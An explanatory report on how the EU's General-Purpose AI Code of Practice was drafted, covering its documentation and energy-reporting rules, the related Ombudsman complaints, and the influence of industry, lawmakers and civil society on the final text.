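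The first draft set out the documentation duties in a table with two columns of ticks, one for information for the AI Office and national authorities and one for information for downstream providers. The second draft broke most entries into detailed lists. In the third draft, the Chairs replaced the table with a Model Documentation Form, with separate columns for the AI Office and for national authorities, and with suggested lengths for many answers.

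*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) kept the form but varied some answers by recipient. The AI Office can ask for a model's exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers get only a range. Under the first two drafts, downstream providers would have received the exact number.

Downstream providers receive their part of the form without asking for it. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the model's provider normally has 14 days to supply it. The wording in the third draft was only "in a timely manner". The AI Office must request its part, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office.

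The form also has no entry for the model's tests and their results, although Article 53 requires technical documentation to include the results. The first two drafts required every provider covered by these rules to describe both. The third draft required this only for models with systemic risk, which the final text covers in the safety and security chapter.

All four versions encourage companies to consider publishing this information, but the final transparency chapter requires them to publish only contact details for requests. The training summary is public because the Act itself requires companies to publish it.

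### The energy exemption

Annex XI of the AI Act requires documentation of a model's known or estimated energy consumption. If the figure is unknown, the provider can estimate it from the computing resources used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said at an event in November 2024 that during the negotiations on the Act "it was hardly possible to measure" AI's effect on energy consumption (Euronews, 2024).

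The first draft called for companies to report which information and methods they used to assess energy consumption. The second called for the energy used in training, the resulting emissions, and the hardware's location and mix of energy sources. The third dropped emissions, location and energy sources, but added the amount of computation needed to run the model on a sample task. If a company could not estimate its training energy because a hardware or computing supplier had not given it critical information, it had to say what was missing.

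In the final form, such a company can enter "N/A" for the amount of energy, but it must still say what kind of information it lacks. Only the AI Office and national authorities can request these answers, so downstream providers and the public do not see them.

Read strictly, the exemption should rarely apply, because companies also report on the same form how many days of chip time the training took. If a company used 400,000 chip-days and each chip drew 400 watts on average, the chips consumed about 3,840 megawatt-hours (400,000 × 24 hours × 0.4 kilowatts). A company that didn't know the chips' exact power draw or the energy used for cooling could still make a rougher estimate. But a company could use the exemption more freely, and the AI Office would find out only if it requested the form.

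Sergey Lagodinsky, a Member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called the exemption a loophole that violated the Act. He wanted the Commission to fix it while assessing the Code, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 29 July 2025 in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*. The Commission found the Code adequate three days later. By the end of October, Lagodinsky had complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

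The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* records that the Commission had told him it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. This is a reasonable answer to a request that the Commission rewrite the text, since independent experts had drafted it, but a less convincing reason not to examine a single clause. The Commission had to judge whether the Code covered the duties in Article 53, which include energy documentation. It had also considered one specific feature, the missing performance indicators, before accepting the Code.

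Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry (case 3162/2025/MIK) on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). She asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting and explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity, as Lagodinsky had suggested. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to do so in July 2026, so that question no longer mattered in practice.

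The inquiry is closed. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the outcome on 8 October. The Ombudsman's conclusions do not bind the Commission.

The Commission can still set a common method for measuring energy use through a delegated act, a binding rule that supplements a law. It has consulted on a possible measurement framework, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Until it adopts such an act, companies that sign the Code can choose their own method, as long as they describe it.

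## Who tried to shape the text, and what did they achieve?

Each side got some of what it asked for. The Chairs dropped two measures that technology companies had opposed, the performance indicators and the duty to check bought datasets, but kept external testing and a firm duty to follow robots.txt. Civil society groups and lawmakers won a duty to consider risks to fundamental rights, but the Chairs left those risks off the mandatory list. Model providers had better access to the Chairs than other participants did and could threaten not to sign, but it is much harder to show that either advantage caused a particular change.

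### The case made by providers and trade groups

The industry mainly argued that the Code should explain the AI Act's duties without adding to them. The Disruptive Competition Project made this case against the first draft in *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. The project belongs to CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies. It objected most to compulsory third-party assessment, which it said EU legislators had already rejected. It argued that providers had the expertise themselves and that very few outsiders could do the work in time. It also wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and the removal of any copyright measure that went beyond existing law.

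*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, made more specific demands about the second draft. It proposed that companies need only make "reasonable efforts" to respect copyright opt-outs and check datasets. It called for parameter counts to be given as ranges instead of exact figures, and for the risk list to include only risks that companies can reduce in the model itself. It also objected to six-monthly reports and warned that the performance indicators would create perverse incentives.

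Companies also complained about the process. CCIA's project noted that model developers made up only 4 percent of participants. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that two campaign groups published in April 2025. Model developers were outnumbered, but this mattered less than it would have in a negotiation because participants did not vote on the text.

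The third draft partly satisfied the industry. Twelve digital trade associations called it "encouraging" but "still insufficient" and said it involved too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

### The case made by lawmakers, civil society and rightsholders

The third draft alarmed people who wanted strong protection for fundamental rights. In late March 2025, seven current and former Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act there wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". Carme Artigas, who had negotiated the Act for the member states during Spain's presidency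 of the Council, also signed.

The lawmakers and the Chairs disagreed about the role of "high-impact capabilities" in the Act. The lawmakers said that these capabilities help determine which models present systemic risk, and that once a model qualifies, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights. The Chairs thought that each risk also had to be specific to those capabilities. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports that reading, but the reading fits awkwardly with the definition's mention of fundamental rights.

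Sixteen organisations and individual experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, supported the lawmakers in the letter *Civil society's urgent warning*. They were also worried about child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They pointed out that if a company did not select a risk, outside assessors would not examine it, and the company could argue that it owed downstream providers no information about that risk.

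The letter also answered three arguments for the third draft's approach. The first was that the Code should stay close to the safety frameworks companies already used. The signatories replied that nearly all of those frameworks ignored human rights, so they were a poor guide to what the Act required. The second was that companies could handle rights risks better in finished products. The signatories replied that training and fine-tuning also create such risks. The third was the Chairs' reading of "high-impact capabilities", which the signatories rejected for the same reasons as the lawmakers.

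Authors often cannot tell whether a company has trained a model on their books, so it is hard for them to complain or check whether the company respected an opt-out. Nina George of the European Writers' Council therefore wanted companies to list every copyrighted work they had used. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), her organisation also said the process had systematically pushed creators and civil society aside.

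### Unequal access to the Chairs

Most of the detailed evidence about access comes from the April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobby papers. The groups wanted a stronger Code, so their account is partisan, but many of its claims are specific, and some match the Commission's own announcements.

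Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitees to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to these meetings. The AI Office had promised everyone minutes, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said participants never received them.

In the working groups, participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Providers were a small minority, so the voting did not favour them. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, only react with emojis, so they could not follow up on a vague answer. Companies, by contrast, could discuss details with the Chairs in workshops.

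Civil society groups also found it hard to coordinate. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards. Many organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Deadlines to request speaking time sometimes passed before participants had received the document under discussion.

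Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, in the same month that providers had their fourth. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. But the Chairs made substantial changes after the third draft, including some that these groups wanted, so the workshop may have been more useful than it seemed.

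Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise because the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunities through the same channels. His claim is hard to reconcile with the separate workshops. The AI Office had originally justified the difference in access by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to providers, which was more convincing because it acknowledged the difference and gave a reason for it.

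According to the investigation, the campaign group Reporters Without Borders walked out. It had raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate output. Other organisations considered leaving but stayed. One representative worried that taking part would let the organisers "rubber stamp" the Code, but also worried that the rules would be weaker if civil society left.

### The contractors

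The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors prepared meetings, handled communications and collected questions. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Their work on the comments matters most because a summary can make an argument look stronger or weaker than it was.

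All three had ties to model providers:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office.
- Accenture, which calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

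Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could still be a political problem, and that it was important to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts. Intellera and CEPS did not reply. The investigation gives no example of a contractor misrepresenting a comment, so it establishes only a risk of bias.

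The two campaign groups said that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025), and on 4 June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the complaint concerned Wavestone and Intellera. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's own tender documents ruled out conflicting interests that could harm the work. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

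### The closed phase, April to July 2025

The Plenary saw no version between the third draft and the final text, but some providers apparently did. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025) that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and received "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". They did not name the companies or say how they knew. The Future Society had taken a position in the dispute by signing the civil society letter. But MediaLaws separately reported that providers were consulted during this period, which makes the general claim more plausible.

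Like providers, the French Senate could still get its views to the Chairs. The European Commission told the Senate that it had passed the Senate's opinion, which included concerns about copyright, to the experts before they finished. The Senate may not have seen the new text, however.

The US government also intervened in April, when its Mission to the EU called the Code excessively burdensome in a letter to the Commission and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the campaign groups' investigation. Kroet reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a letter that pushed back against the Code. The letter came too late to explain the weaker rules in the third draft, which came out in March. Technology businesses also pressed for a delay in enforcing the Act. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose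 AI code of practice* noted that the Commission refused.

Reactions to the final text only partly followed the division between the camps. Brando Benifei, who had led the Act through Parliament and signed the March letter, said "pressure from large developers has been felt" but also called for rigorous enforcement, according to ANSA (2025). He and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the compromise as a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Virkkunen said the Code was aligned with the needs of the AI stakeholders who had helped design it. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defended it as a source of lessons for other governments, many of which were moving away from strict AI regulation.

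### Why refusing to sign gave providers leverage

The Code would be useful only if large providers signed it, because otherwise the AI Office would have to examine each company's own method of compliance. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that the drafters wanted to concede enough for them to sign. The civil society letter said that the Chairs were under "huge pressure" to maximise signatures.

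Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had strengthened this leverage unnecessarily by treating large companies' signatures as the measure of success. Because the Act also binds companies that refuse to sign, they thought the Commission could have adopted a stricter Code without the companies' agreement. The law at the time allowed this, but a dispute with the largest US providers would have been politically damaging, especially while the US government was threatening tariffs over EU digital rules.

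Threats not to sign were most useful to companies that might still sign. Google cast doubt on its participation in early 2025 but signed that summer, as did Amazon and Microsoft, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI also signed, while xAI signed only one chapter. Meta said in February that it would not sign, or at least not without significant changes, and refused the final text in July. Evidently, either the Chairs did not concede enough to change Meta's mind, or Meta had objections that no acceptable Code could have met.

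### Did the lobbying change the text?

Comparing demands with the final text gives a mixed result for both sides.

| Demand | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the performance indicators | Industry paper | Met: the Chairs removed them |
| Weaken the duty to check bought datasets | Google, Microsoft | Met: the Chairs deleted it |
| Make assessment of discrimination optional | Google, Microsoft | Partly met: companies must consider it, but need not treat it as systemic |
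| Let providers decide whether to use outside assessors | CCIA | Not met: outside evaluation is the default, with exceptions |
| Require only "reasonable efforts" on copyright opt-outs | Industry paper | Not met: companies must follow robots.txt and some other protocols |
| Require firm compliance with opt-outs other than robots.txt | COMMUNIA, rightsholders | Mostly met: the duty covers protocols that meet set conditions |
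| Require stringent outside assessments | interface | Partly met: the duty remains, but outsiders only evaluate the model |
| Make assessment of fundamental rights risks mandatory | Lawmakers, civil society | Partly met: companies must consider these risks |
| Cover pirate sites without waiting for official recognition | Rättighetsalliansen | Not met |
| List every copyrighted work used in training | European writers | Not met |

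If a demand was followed by a matching change, that is some evidence of influence, but other participants may have wanted the same change, or the Chairs may have reached it on their own. For example, Google and Microsoft complained that the copyright measures reversed the burden of proof, but according to COMMUNIA, they were far from the only critics of the dataset rule.

The campaign groups also overstated one change. They wrote that a ban on copyright-infringing uses had become a duty to make reasonable efforts against infringing output, but the third draft kept the ban for all models except open-source ones.

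The Chairs' explanations do not rule out influence either. They said they removed the performance indicators mainly because of the risk of specification gaming, a concern similar to the industry paper's warning about perverse incentives. The paper may have persuaded them, which is a legitimate result of a consultation, or they may have thought of the argument themselves. Lobbying would be more troubling if the Chairs had accepted weak arguments from companies whose signatures they needed.

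Discrimination is the campaign groups' strongest example. In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft both asked for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. Their wording was identical, which suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source. Between the second and third drafts, a week after Meta and Google criticised the Code, Virkkunen also promised that it would not create "any extra burden". However, the investigation does not show that the papers reached the Chairs. The Chairs also had a legal argument for the change, and they partly reversed it after lawmakers and civil society objected.

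Company pressure alone does not easily explain the changes made in the final phase. Providers apparently had their greatest advantage in access then, but the Chairs tightened some safety rules, such as the one on releasing a model, and loosened others, such as the one on publishing safety documents.
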